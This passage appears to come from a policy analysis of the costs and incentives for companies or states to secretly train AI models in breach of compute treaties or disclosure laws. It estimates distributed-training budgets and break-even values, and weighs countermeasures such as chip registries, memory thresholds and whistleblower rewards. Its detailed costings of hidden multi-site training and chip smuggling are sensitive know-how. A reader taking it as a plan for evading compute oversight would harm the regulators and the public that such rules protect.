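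| GPT-4 | 1,616 | 0.2% |
| California threshold, 10^26, fast connections | 4,768 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 9,850 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 | 46,080 | 7% |
| California threshold, 10^26 | 75,296 | 11% |
| 10^27, fast connections | 541,408 | 82% |

The difficulty of getting chips would therefore not prevent a run of 10^25 FLOP, and probably not one of 10^26. A run of 10^27 FLOP on small sites would need most of the chips that many smugglers delivered to many customers over several years. Even the low end of the diversion estimate for 2029 would supply every network in the table except the one for 10^27 FLOP. A state with 200,000 hidden chips might use a few larger secret facilities instead of small sites, since they would waste less computing.

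Such a stockpile would still be small compared with what rivals could use. Larsen estimates that a project with a tenth of the compute would take about six times as long (80% range 3.5 to 8) to complete an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. So an evader could have more than enough hardware to exceed a training threshold and still progress slowly towards the most advanced systems.

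### Gaming cards and volunteers' computers

An evader that could not buy data-centre chips might turn to high-end gaming graphics cards. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, studied these cards as a way around American export controls, from which they are largely exempt. According to its paper *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, such a card costs less than a tenth as much as a data-centre chip and offers three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. But data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035.

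Gaming cards at a tenth of the price and a third of the speed would cut the chip bill for a given amount of training by about two-thirds. The saving on the whole network would be smaller, because an evader would need about 1,600 cards to replace the 544 chips in the 10^25 network, along with more servers and electricity. IAPS also lists problems with driver software, the physical shape of the cards and the lack of technical support, which it considers manageable with a substantial engineering effort. Nvidia's licence prohibits using the drivers in data centres, but this would be unlikely to deter someone already breaking the law.

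IAPS, writing before the release of GPT-5, thought that a well-resourced Chinese effort could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years, and that better enforcement would cut this to about a third. It expected buyers to turn to gaming cards only if they lacked better options. That fits James's report that Chinese buyers were adapting gaming cards in mid-2026, when smuggled data-centre chips had become scarce and expensive. Gaming cards therefore limit how far a shortage of data-centre chips could raise an evader's costs.

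Volunteers' computers are a less promising substitute. Epoch AI uses two earlier projects to judge how much computing a public network might attract. One of them, Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twice the EU's threshold. But most home computers could not hold a large model. The sixfold loss that Epoch AI suggests for 10,000 replicas would also reduce the local-equivalent compute to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

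The other comparison is with Bitcoin, whose miners own about $30 billion of equipment. That much money would pay for a data centre of about one gigawatt, which could train a model using 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin's specialised chips cannot train AI models, so the comparison shows only how much hardware people will buy if a network pays them. Epoch AI concludes from the two examples that today's decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

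An evader that needs secrecy could use little of this capacity, and paying the participants would remove much of the saving.

### What the hardware bill leaves out

Besides the chips, an evader has to pay for everything else it needs to train a model. At the scale of the $31 million network for 10^25 FLOP, for example, these other costs can exceed the cost of the hardware.

Research compute is the least certain item. Before a final run, a developer tests ideas and settings on smaller models, and some larger runs fail. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only a minority of this went to the final training runs of models it released. The final run also seems to have been a minority of the spending behind DeepSeek's models. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had earlier spent roughly $180 million on two data centres,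 according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. That is nearly 30 times Rahman's figure for the cost of matching DeepSeek-V3's compute, although High-Flyer also wanted the chips for research on financial markets.

An evader that copied published methods would need far fewer experiments than a company trying to build the most advanced models. It could also run most of them in an ordinary cluster, which avoids the compute lost by spreading work across distant sites. Renting enough chips for 10^25 FLOP in one place costs about $10 million, so experiments that used between 0.2 and 3 times the final run's local-equivalent compute would cost $2 million to $30 million. If a treaty also restricted research, the evader might have to run the experiments on its own distributed network, which would take longer or require more chips.

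Staff are the other large expense. Cottier and colleagues found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing several frontier models, compared with 2% to 6% for energy. Rahman argues that a distributed operation needs a much larger team than a single cluster because someone has to install and maintain equipment at every site, but doesn't estimate the team's size. Employing 20 to 50 people for two years at $300,000 a year each would cost $12 million to $30 million.

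Electricity would cost far less than the hardware. Parshall calculates that a site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts, including cooling, which is as much as 20 American households. Thirty-four such sites would use about 16 million kilowatt-hours in 740 days. At an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $2.4 million, or 8% of the hardware bill.

The sites need space, cooling and electrical work. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* assumes that hardware makes up about 80% of the cost of owning a large installation, so everything else, including electricity, adds about 25% to the hardware bill. Small, scattered sites lack the economies of scale of a large one, so 25% to 50% of the hardware bill, or $8 million to $15 million, seems a reasonable range for an evader.

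Chips also break down. Rahman cites Meta's experience with Llama 3.1, in which hardware failed about once per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the 544 chips would have about 190 failures in 740 days, or one every four days across the 34 sites. Methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo let the other sites keep training while one is down. Repairs would cost about $5 million if every failure required a new chip, and about $2 million if a third of them did.

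There is no good estimate of what training data would cost an evader. Public collections of web text are free to download, but specialised data for later stages of training can be expensive, so the estimate below includes up to a tenth of the hardware bill for data.

After training the model, an evader would have to run it. It could use the same chips, and would then pay mainly for electricity, premises and staff. Serving many users could require several times as much hardware. The total below leaves out the cost of running the model because it depends so much on the evader's purpose.

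### The total as a multiple of the hardware bill

| Item | Low ($ million) | High ($ million) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 31 | 31 | Rahman's prices, no premium |
| Sites and electricity | 8 | 15 | 25% to 50% of the hardware bill |
| Repairs | 2 | 5 | A third of failures, or all of them, need a new chip |
| Staff | 12 | 30 | 20 to 50 people for two years at $300,000 a year |
| Data | 0 | 3 | Up to a tenth of the hardware bill |
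| Research compute | 2 | 30 | 0.2 to 3 times the final run, rented in one cluster |
| **Total** | **55** | **114** | **1.8 to 3.7 times the hardware bill** |

The multiple is similar for a larger run. With the same assumptions and a staff of 100 to 200, a run on the $240 million network that could reach 10^26 FLOP with fast connections would cost roughly $390 million to $830 million in total, or 1.6 to 3.5 times the hardware bill. A reasonable range for either run is therefore 1.5 to 4 times. An evader that copies known methods with a small team would be at the low end, and one that does a good deal of its own research would be at the high end.

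These totals assume the evader can buy chips at ordinary prices. If it had to pay the usual smuggling premium of 1.5 to 2 times, the 10^25 run would cost $70 million to $145 million in total, or 2.3 to 4.7 times the original hardware bill. At late-2026 asking prices for B300 servers, the total would be about $180 million to $270 million, or six to nine times that bill.

A compliant developer also pays for staff, data and experiments. If it rented a cluster for $10 million and otherwise had the same expenses, it would spend about $24 million to $73 million. An evader that paid ordinary prices for its chips would spend about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much on the whole project, although its hardware costs three times as much.

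## Why does an evader weigh the cost differently from a compliant developer?

A developer allowed to use one large cluster would choose it, because distributing a 10^25 FLOP training run roughly triples the hardware cost and produces a worse model. Rahman calls the extra cost of distributed training "economically unpalatable" at present, but says developers may become willing to pay it if regulation hinders them.

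An evader facing a prohibition cannot train on a single cluster, because inspectors would probably find it. It can train in secret at many sites or settle for the best legal option, such as running existing models or training smaller ones. The price of a single cluster is irrelevant to this choice. The evader has to decide whether the forbidden capability is worth the full expense of getting it and the risk of being caught.

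### The condition for evading

Evasion pays if

(1 − p) × s × ΔV − p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the authorities catch the evader before it can use the model, and s is the chance that the training works if nobody interferes. ΔV is the value of the capability to the evader over and above its best lawful option. L is what the evader loses if caught, beyond the money it has already spent. For a company, that could include fines, lost customers and prison sentences for its managers, and for a state, sanctions or a military attack. C is the total cost of the project, which the evader pays whatever happens. Solving for ΔV gives the break-even value, the least the capability must be worth for evasion to pay:

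ΔV = (C + p × L) / ((1 − p) × s)

This reasoning comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published 1968) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders need no unusual motives. They act differently from other people "because their benefits and costs differ", and an evader differs from a compliant developer in the same way.

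Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where Y is the gain, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is the value the offender places on a sum of money. For someone indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − p × f. Becker assumes the offender keeps the gain even if convicted, whereas the condition above assumes that an evader who is caught loses it.

In 1972, Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the same approach to tax. Their result, which Sandmo restates in *An Evasive Topic*, is that a taxpayer will hide some income if the tax rate is higher than the penalty rate multiplied by the chance of detection. If the penalty is twice the tax, hiding income pays whenever the chance of detection is below one half. Real audit rates are well below 10%, so the model appears to predict that almost everyone cheats.

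Sandmo gives several reasons why so many people do not evade tax. Taxpayers may overestimate the risk of an audit. Employers report wages directly to the tax authority, so most employees could not hide theirs. Some people would be ashamed to be caught, and others would feel guilty even if they were not. An AI company's managers and engineers could have similar feelings, so there would probably be fewer evaders than the condition predicts. These feelings may be weaker in a state project, whose staff may believe they are serving their country.

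### Worked break-even values

Suppose that the training is certain to work (s = 1) and that the evader's only expense is the $31 million of hardware for 10^25 FLOP. If it has no chance of being caught, the model must be worth at least $31 million. If it has an even chance of being caught and would then lose a further $1 billion, the break-even value is

($31 million + 0.5 × $1 billion) / 0.5 = $1.06 billion

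Only $62 million of this comes from the hardware. The table shows the same calculation for other chances of being caught and for Rahman's $3.8 billion network, which reaches 10^26 FLOP using small sites with slow connections.

| Chance of being caught | $31 million project, no further loss | $31 million project, L = $1 billion | $3.8 billion project, no further loss | $3.8 billion project, L = $1 billion |
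|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $31 million | $31 million | $3.8 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 10% | $34 million | $146 million | $4.2 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 50% | $62 million | $1.06 billion | $7.6 billion | $8.6 billion |
| 90% | $310 million | $9.3 billion | $38 billion | $47 billion |

For the cheaper project, the expected loss from being caught can exceed the price of the chips even when detection is unlikely. If the evader stands to lose $1 billion, a 3% chance of being caught adds about as much to its expected cost as the hardware does. Staff, premises and experiments could raise the project's cost to as much as $114 million, but with a 50% chance of being caught, the value needed to break even would rise only from $1.06 billion to $1.23 billion.

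A $1 billion penalty makes much less difference to the $3.8 billion project, because the evader already risks losing nearly four times as much on hardware. But with fast connections, the hardware would cost only about $240 million, and the break-even value at even odds would be about $1.5 billion. A large run would then be much more like the cheaper project, with the penalty making up most of the evader's potential loss.

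The risk of technical failure raises all these values, and an even chance of failure doubles them. The actual increase might be smaller, because an evader could stop a run that was going badly and use the chips for something else.

The chance of being caught, p, matters more than the size of the penalty, L. If p starts at 0.50 in the $31 million project, a 10% increase in L raises the break-even value by 9%. A 10% increase in p, to 0.55, raises it by 22%, because it increases the expected penalty and also makes the evader less likely to enjoy the gain. In Becker's formula, the two changes would have the same effect on a risk-neutral offender.

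### When the evader is caught

If inspectors find the sites halfway through training, the evader has gained little from its spending. Once training is complete, it may have a copy of the model elsewhere. Barnett considers verified deletion an unsolved problem. Developers routinely save many copies of a model during training, and even if a developer deleted all of them, it might not be able to prove it to a suspicious government.

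An evader caught that late might keep the capability, in which case Becker's version of the formula fits better. For the $31 million project with L at $1 billion, the break-even value would then be $531 million if the chance of being caught were 50%, half the figure in the table. If the chance were 90%, it would be $931 million instead of $9.3 billion. These figures are probably too low, since an evader under surveillance might not dare to run its copy.

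An evader has a reason to finish quickly because the risk of detection grows with the length of a run. Suppose it has a 3% chance of being caught each month. Over two years, the chance of being caught is about 50%, and the break-even value with L at $1 billion is about $1.1 billion. Finishing in four and a half months would require nearly 400 sites and about $300 million of hardware, ten times the hardware cost of the two-year run. An evader would still choose the faster run, because it would lower the chance of being caught to 13% and the break-even value to about $490 million.

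This assumes that the monthly risk does not depend on the number of sites, which might be true if the main danger were an informer at headquarters. Rahman notes that a larger, faster operation is also more visible. If every site carried the same small risk each month, the fast run would have an 80% chance of being caught, and its break-even value would be about $5.5 billion. The evader would then do better to go slowly. Nobody has data showing which assumption is more accurate, so an evader would also have to guess.

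The formula also treats an evader as a single person who is indifferent to risk. In a company, the managers who approve the project might go to prison if it fails, while shareholders would receive most of the profit if it succeeds. These managers would want much better odds than the table implies. A very small company might be more reckless, because a fine cannot take more than the company owns.

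### Why disclosure rules give so little reason to evade

Under a disclosure rule, a developer could train the same model openly, so ΔV is only the cost of complying plus whatever value the developer places on secrecy. This is closer to tax evasion than to the crimes Becker analyzed, because the evader is avoiding a small burden.

Under California's SB 53, large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish required documents, failing to report incidents, making false statements or breaking their own safety frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). New York's RAISE Act covers a similar list of violations, with penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Developing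 a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement costs a large developer another $1,000 a day, or $740,000 over a 740-day run, plus any share of the regulator's expenses that it owes.

RAISE requires large developers to send in a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, unless they agree on another schedule. If a court treated eight missing summaries as separate violations and imposed the maximum penalty for each, the total would be $22 million.

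Lawmakers considered higher penalties. The original RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). An earlier version of SB 53 also had a $10 million maximum, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. At October 2026 rental prices, a 10^26 FLOP run in one cluster would cost about $100 million, so those caps would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

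The EU can punish a large company much more severely. Article 101 of the AI Act lets it fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million.

Complying costs much less. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with a stricter draft of the EU rules. It assumed five extra employees on San Francisco salaries, who would spend three months evaluating a 10^24 FLOP model and longer on larger ones. It also included outside evaluations, documentation and a quality management system. The total is about €1 million for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, or 0.42% of the developer's investment in the model, and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26 FLOP, or 0.07%.

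The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, so it had a reason to estimate low costs, and it left out the cost of safety work that the leading companies already do. But Rinehart (2025), a critic of regulation, arrived at similar amounts in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. Rinehart asked several language models how many hours a company would need to comply with an earlier and more demanding draft of the RAISE Act. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost $214,000 to $562,000. The method is weak, as the wide range suggests, but even the highest estimate amounts to only about one and a half full-time jobs.

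In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage judged that a well-prepared large company would need at most one more program manager, one more lawyer and one more engineer to meet the EU code's provisions on systemic risk. *SB 53 FAQs* argues that a company already complying with similar laws would have little more to do to comply with California's SB 53, and that the EU code calls for a more comprehensive safety framework than SB 53 does.

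| Law | Maximum penalty | Estimated cost of complying |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Little extra for a company that complies with similar laws |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day without a disclosure statement | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, based on an earlier draft |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €1 million to €1.4 million per model, based on a stricter draft |

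Distributed training would cost a company far more than it could save in compliance costs. Rahman's $3.8 billion network costs about $3.7 billion more than a single cluster for 10^26 FLOP. If no chips sat idle and η were the only source of waste, the difference would still be about $2.3 billion. With the larger sites that current law allows, the difference could shrink to about $20 million. That is still more than ten times the estimated cost of compliance, and the company would also have to run many sites and risk a fine.

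A company determined to break SB 53 could train in an ordinary data centre and not file the documents, so it would not need distributed training. If compliance costs about $1 million and the maximum fine for one violation is also $1 million, Sandmo's condition suggests that not filing would pay unless the company were certain to be caught. Fines this small cannot be the main reason companies comply. Their customers, investors and employees would notice a missing safety framework, and a company that sells its model cannot hide that the model exists.

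An exception is a company that expects the required tests to reveal something that would keep its model off the market. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn, so the company could lose all its European sales of the model. A disclosure rule then works like a prohibition, and the company may have good reason to evade it. However, it would have to hide the test results as well as the training, and distributing the chips does not help hide the results.

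### What could a prohibited model be worth to a company?

For a company, ΔV is how much more profit it could make from a prohibited model than from the best lawful one. The sums AI companies handle suggest this could be large. The break-even value of $1.06 billion is what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in about ten days, at the rate Josh You reports for the third quarter of 2026. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion after a funding round in April 2025, according to *SB 53 FAQs*, and reportedly valued xAI at up to $200 billion later that year.

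But these companies sell their models openly. Anyone selling an unusually capable model under a prohibition would have to explain where it came from, and each customer would be another potential witness. The seller might claim that it was a lawful model with better algorithms, but that would give inspectors a reason to examine its code and training records.

A safer plan would be to use the model only inside the company. Suppose it made 1,000 engineers, who each cost $300,000 a year, 10% more productive than the best lawful model could. That would be worth $30 million a year, which would pay for the $31 million of hardware in about a year but take more than 35 years to reach $1.06 billion. A trading firm or a drug company might gain more from one good result, though it would have to explain that success too.

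The company also has to build a better model than those that already exist, which would stay legal to use under Barnett's regime. Some of those were trained with at least 16 times the quality-adjusted compute of the $31 million network. Better algorithms would take nearly seven years to close that gap at the pace Rahman assumes under a treaty. Until then, a company that can rent one of these models would gain little or nothing from the network.

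A $31 million network is enough to break the rule, but it may not produce a model worth the risk. A company that wanted to surpass the lawful models would need a much larger network, or it could secretly train an existing open model further. The $31 million network would make most sense for a company that had no other way to get good models, or that expected existing models to be banned too.

The most successful companies would lose the most if they were caught. If discovery would destroy a business worth $300 billion, even a 1% chance of being caught adds $3 billion to the expected cost, about a hundred times the price of the hardware. A new company with no other business would lose less but have more trouble raising the money.

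### What could it be worth to a state?

A government can gain from a model without selling it or explaining where it came from. It might want one for cyber operations, weapons research or intelligence, or to develop better AI. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* warns that states may race to use powerful AI for strategic advantage and to sabotage one another's systems. Barnett expects the incentives to be especially strong for models that can automate AI research, and thinks either side in a war might see advanced AI as a way to win outright.

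Nobody can reliably price a military advantage, but defence budgets give a sense of scale. The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defence. The break-even value for the most expensive network at even odds is $8.6 billion, about 1% of that. A major power that expected even a modest military advantage could easily justify buying the hardware.

The penalty could also be much larger for a state. Barnett thinks that enforcement might, in extreme cases, require military force against an AI project. If a government valued the loss from such an attack at $100 billion and had a 50% chance of being caught, its break-even value would be about $100 billion with the cheapest hardware in the table and $108 billion with the most expensive, so the price of chips would hardly affect its decision.

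Rivalry increases ΔV because the value of a government's best lawful option depends on what other governments do. Complying leaves a government no worse off than its rivals if they keep the treaty, but it could fall behind if they cheat. A secret model is therefore more valuable to a government that suspects its rivals of cheating. That suspicion gives it a reason to cheat, which gives its rivals a reason to cheat too, even if they would all prefer the treaty to hold.

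But governments would sign such a treaty only if they feared the technology. AI Frontiers argues that China would have a strong incentive to agree if advanced AI caused severe instability and the United States slowed its own development and offered mutual inspections. A government that believed a more powerful model might escape its control would run the same risk with its own secret project, so its ΔV could be low or even negative.

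This fear might not be enough to prevent cheating. A government could believe unlimited development would be disastrous and still think a model slightly better than its rival's would be safe. A stricter treaty would not remove the temptation, because being slightly ahead would still be an advantage. Barnett expects people to disagree about how dangerous a given model is, and thinks the danger may be less obvious when the model automates research than when it can do harm directly. Fear may therefore do less to deter governments from building models that automate research, even though they may have the most to gain from them.

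A secret project may also take a long time to produce a useful model, because it would progress much more slowly than rivals with far more compute. A government would have to keep the project secret throughout that time, unless a less capable model that was ready sooner would be worth having.

### Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment programme

Iraq faced a similar choice in the 1980s, when it secretly tried to enrich uranium for a nuclear weapon. It was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allowed it to pursue peaceful nuclear energy but not to build a bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope used in such weapons, while modern weapon designs usually require about 90%.

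One of Iraq's methods was electromagnetic isotope separation. A machine turns uranium into a beam of charged atoms and sends it through a strong magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 atoms follow a slightly tighter curve than the rest, so they land in a different collector. The process is slow and uses a lot of electricity. The United States had used it to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb but stopped using it for large-scale enrichment soon after the war, because gaseous diffusion was cheaper.

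A company making reactor fuel would have rejected the electromagnetic method on cost alone. Iraq chose it anyway because much of the science was public and Iraqi engineers could build many of the parts. Iraq also pursued other methods, including gas centrifuges, which gave it some protection if one failed. It built an electromagnetic plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and began a second at Ash Sharqat. Estimates from 1991 put the cost at several billion dollars, but these are very uncertain.

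In terms of the condition for evading, Iraq accepted a very high C because it valued a bomb highly and had no lawful way to get one. It also had reason to think that p was low. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, routinely inspected only the sites and material that Iraq had declared. The agency did not uncover the electromagnetic programme until 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers.

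Iraq got little for its money. The IAEA later found no sign that it had produced more than a few grams of weapon-usable material by its own methods. Inspectors destroyed or removed what was left of the programme. The Security Council had first imposed economic sanctions over the invasion of Kuwait, and it kept them in place for years, partly because of Iraq's weapons programmes.

Iraq's experience confirms that a determined state may use a method no lawful producer would consider. It is little evidence of how often states would do so, because many others had the money for such a programme and did not start one. It also shows that spending heavily on an inefficient method does not make it work, so an evader should not assume that s is close to 1.

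Iraq's case differs from AI in two ways. First, Iraq's leaders knew what a nuclear weapon could do and had no lawful substitute for one, whereas an evader under the draft treaty could keep using powerful existing models and would have to guess how much better a secret one would be. Second, inspectors could remove Iraq's uranium and blow up its machines, but inspectors who arrived after an AI model had been trained could seize the chips and still not be sure they had found every copy of the model.

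## How far can regulators raise the price of evasion?

Regulators can discourage an evader by raising the cost of the run, the chance of detection or the loss if caught. The loss is the easiest to raise on paper, because a legislature only has to set a larger fine. But a larger fine does nothing if nobody finds the evader, and no regulator can fine a foreign government. Most proposals therefore try to make the run more expensive or easier to detect.

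Rahman rated six such measures by how well they would work and how much they would burden people who are not training anything in secret.

| Measure | Mainly raises | Effectiveness against non-state evaders | Effectiveness against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | Detection | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programme | Detection | High | Low | Very low |
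| Memory threshold | Cost and number of sites | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Detection | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Bandwidth caps | Cost | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Detection | Very low | Very low | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, and nobody has tried the measures against a real distributed run. The ratings also have no numbers attached, so "high" could describe a 50% or a 95% chance of detection. For the $31 million project that would lose a further $1 billion if caught, the break-even value is about $1 billion at 50% and nearly $20 billion at 95%.

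Rahman recommends the first four measures and rejects the other two, because bandwidth caps would also have to slow ordinary households' connections and encrypted training traffic is hard to tell from other traffic.

### The memory threshold

The draft treaty's registration threshold originally counted only computing speed, so a site below it could have any amount of memory. For example, 50 A100s are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280. An evader can therefore use them to train a larger model and overtrain it less.

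Rahman proposed that owners should have to register any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory, and MIRI added this to the treaty's definition in April 2026. This reduces the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from about 250 billion parameters to 91 billion. An evader can accept the smaller model or split a larger one among several sites, which wastes some computing because the activations sent between sites are compressed.

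In May, Rahman estimated that the change would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model by roughly 50% and require about five times as many sites for the same model quality. In its April summary, MIRI gave the same fivefold increase in sites but wrote that the change "nearly doubles" the cost of frontier-scale models. Both cost estimates can be right because they refer to runs of different sizes.

A rough check gives a similar result for networks of A100s. If each site may hold only 16 of these chips instead of 50, five times as many sites contain 1.6 times as many chips, and the hardware costs about 60% more. The figures fit the $31 million network less well because its GH200 chips have 144 gigabytes each. Only eight would fit within the limit, and five times as many sites would need 2.5 times as many chips, so an evader would probably switch to another chip.

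The limit also does not affect several of Rahman's networks. The cheapest one, for 10^24 FLOP, and the two most expensive already use sites of 16 H100s, which have exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The cheapest networks for 10^25 FLOP with connections of 300 megabits or 1 gigabit per second also use sites of this size. An evader with fast connections would therefore pay nothing extra to reach 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute, though its model would be somewhat worse than one trained at sites with more memory.

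Where the limit applies, the extra money hardly matters. A 50% increase raises the cost of the 10^25 FLOP network from $31 million to $46 million. If the evader has a 50% chance of being caught and would then lose a further $1 billion, the break-even value rises about 3%, from $1.06 billion to $1.09 billion.

The additional sites could matter far more. Suppose the original 34-site network has a 50% chance of being caught during its two-year run. The table shows how that chance changes if the evader has to use 170 sites, depending on how much of the risk comes from the sites themselves.

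| Share of the risk that grows with the number of sites | Chance of being caught with 170 sites | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $1.09 billion |
| Half | 88% | $7.4 billion |
| All | 97% | $32 billion |

Nobody knows which row is most accurate. More sites mean more leases, deliveries, repairs and staff that an investigator might notice, but the threshold is of little use unless someone is looking for these signs.

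Rahman considers the burden on lawful users low, because workstations with four to eight chips and standard servers with 640 gigabytes stay below the limit. That seems too optimistic. The paper also states that only clusters with 4,000 gigabytes or more would need registration, which conflicts with the proposed limit of 1,280 gigabytes. Under the lower limit, a university with three eight-chip A100 servers would have to declare them, although together they are slower than eight H100s. So would the owner of a single 1,536-gigabyte server with eight AMD MI300X chips. Under the draft treaty, these owners would also have to move their machines to a facility open to inspection, a much heavier burden than registration.

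MIRI's summary refers to high-bandwidth memory, the type used in data-centre chips. Gaming cards use a different type, so a limit on high-bandwidth memory alone would exempt them, whether they belong to a company rendering films or to an evader. The cards' speed would still count towards the 16 H100-equivalents.

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry records who owns each chip and requires owners to report when they sell, move or scrap one. A registry is particularly useful against distributed training, which needs more chips than training in a single cluster to get the same result. It has to track individual chips because a list of large clusters would miss a distributed run.

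A register can be wrong about where a chip is, so Rahman would combine it with location verification, a method that Brass and Aarne proposed in 2024. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a cryptographic signature, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow connection can only make the chip appear farther away than it is.

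This precision is enough to show that a chip sold to Singapore is not in Beijing, but not to identify the building it is in. Rahman expects that the authorities could track down the sites from the chips' reports, which would require much finer measurements or a registered address to visit. The authorities would also get a warning if many chips stopped responding.

A location check also doesn't show what a chip is being used for. Sixteen chips in a permitted country would pass whether they were serving a hospital or taking part in a secret training run. The authorities would have to notice from ownership records that one organiser controlled 34 such sites, and then find out why.

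Other proposals would build the controls into the chip. With offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a licence that the authorities renew periodically, so an evader could not escape the control by disconnecting the chip. Another mechanism, called a fixed set, would allow chips to exchange data at high speed only within an approved group. Restricting only fast connections would not stop DiLoCo, which was designed for slow ones, although Rahman says that a fixed set would block the communication DiLoCo depends on.

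The United States may soon require a limited form of tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Department of Commerce would have to require a security mechanism for advanced chips exported to or transferred within foreign countries. The department could choose location signals, but periodic audits of the buyer would also satisfy the law. Companies would have to report any case, including tampering, in which the mechanism could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of prohibited countries.

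Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill does not require audits to be random or unannounced, so a buyer could prepare for them. The one-year deadline was 180 days in the original bill, and stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. The bill would allow, but not require, the Department of Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, which would be the closest thing in the bill to a chip registry.

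The industry disputes whether the technology is ready. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed this account.

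The bill gained support in early December 2026. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a set of chip measures. Five days later, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the text requires businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote within the week. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act as one of three export control bills included in the defence bill. The Act was not yet law as of 9 December.

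Even if Congress passes it, the Act will do little against evasion of today's rules on models. The committee's version is meant to detect whether chips in foreign countries have reached a prohibited destination, so it would not cover a company that secretly trained a model on chips in Nevada. The Act would help compute rules mainly by getting manufacturers to develop and test a tracking method that a later law or treaty could use more widely.

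### Informers, payments and inspections

A whistleblower programme needs no new chips, so it could start immediately. It also becomes more effective as a secret operation grows. If each of 35 people who know about a secret run has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year, the chance that at least one reports it within two years is about 50%. With 100 people, it is 87%. The 1% is only an illustration, and a technician who services a single site may not know enough to report anything useful.

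MIRI argues that a secret network would need "tens of thousands of nodes", and that nobody could guarantee that all the technicians who visited them would stay silent. Only extremely large runs would need that many nodes. Rahman's network for 10^26 FLOP has 4,706 sites, the one for 10^25 has 34, and the one that breaks the draft treaty's ban has two. A handful of loyal employees could run two sites, so whistleblowing is least effective against the cheapest violation.

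Money may persuade people who would otherwise keep quiet. The American securities regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties their reports lead to, and Rahman suggests a similar programme for unauthorised training runs. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would introduce such rewards for reports of export violations. According to the bill's text in the Congressional Record (2026), informants could report anonymously, though they might have to reveal their identity to collect a reward. An employer who retaliated against them would owe twice their lost pay. Foreigners would also be eligible, which partly answers Rahman's objection that one country's programme cannot easily reach people abroad. But an American court could do little to protect an informant working on a foreign government's secret project.

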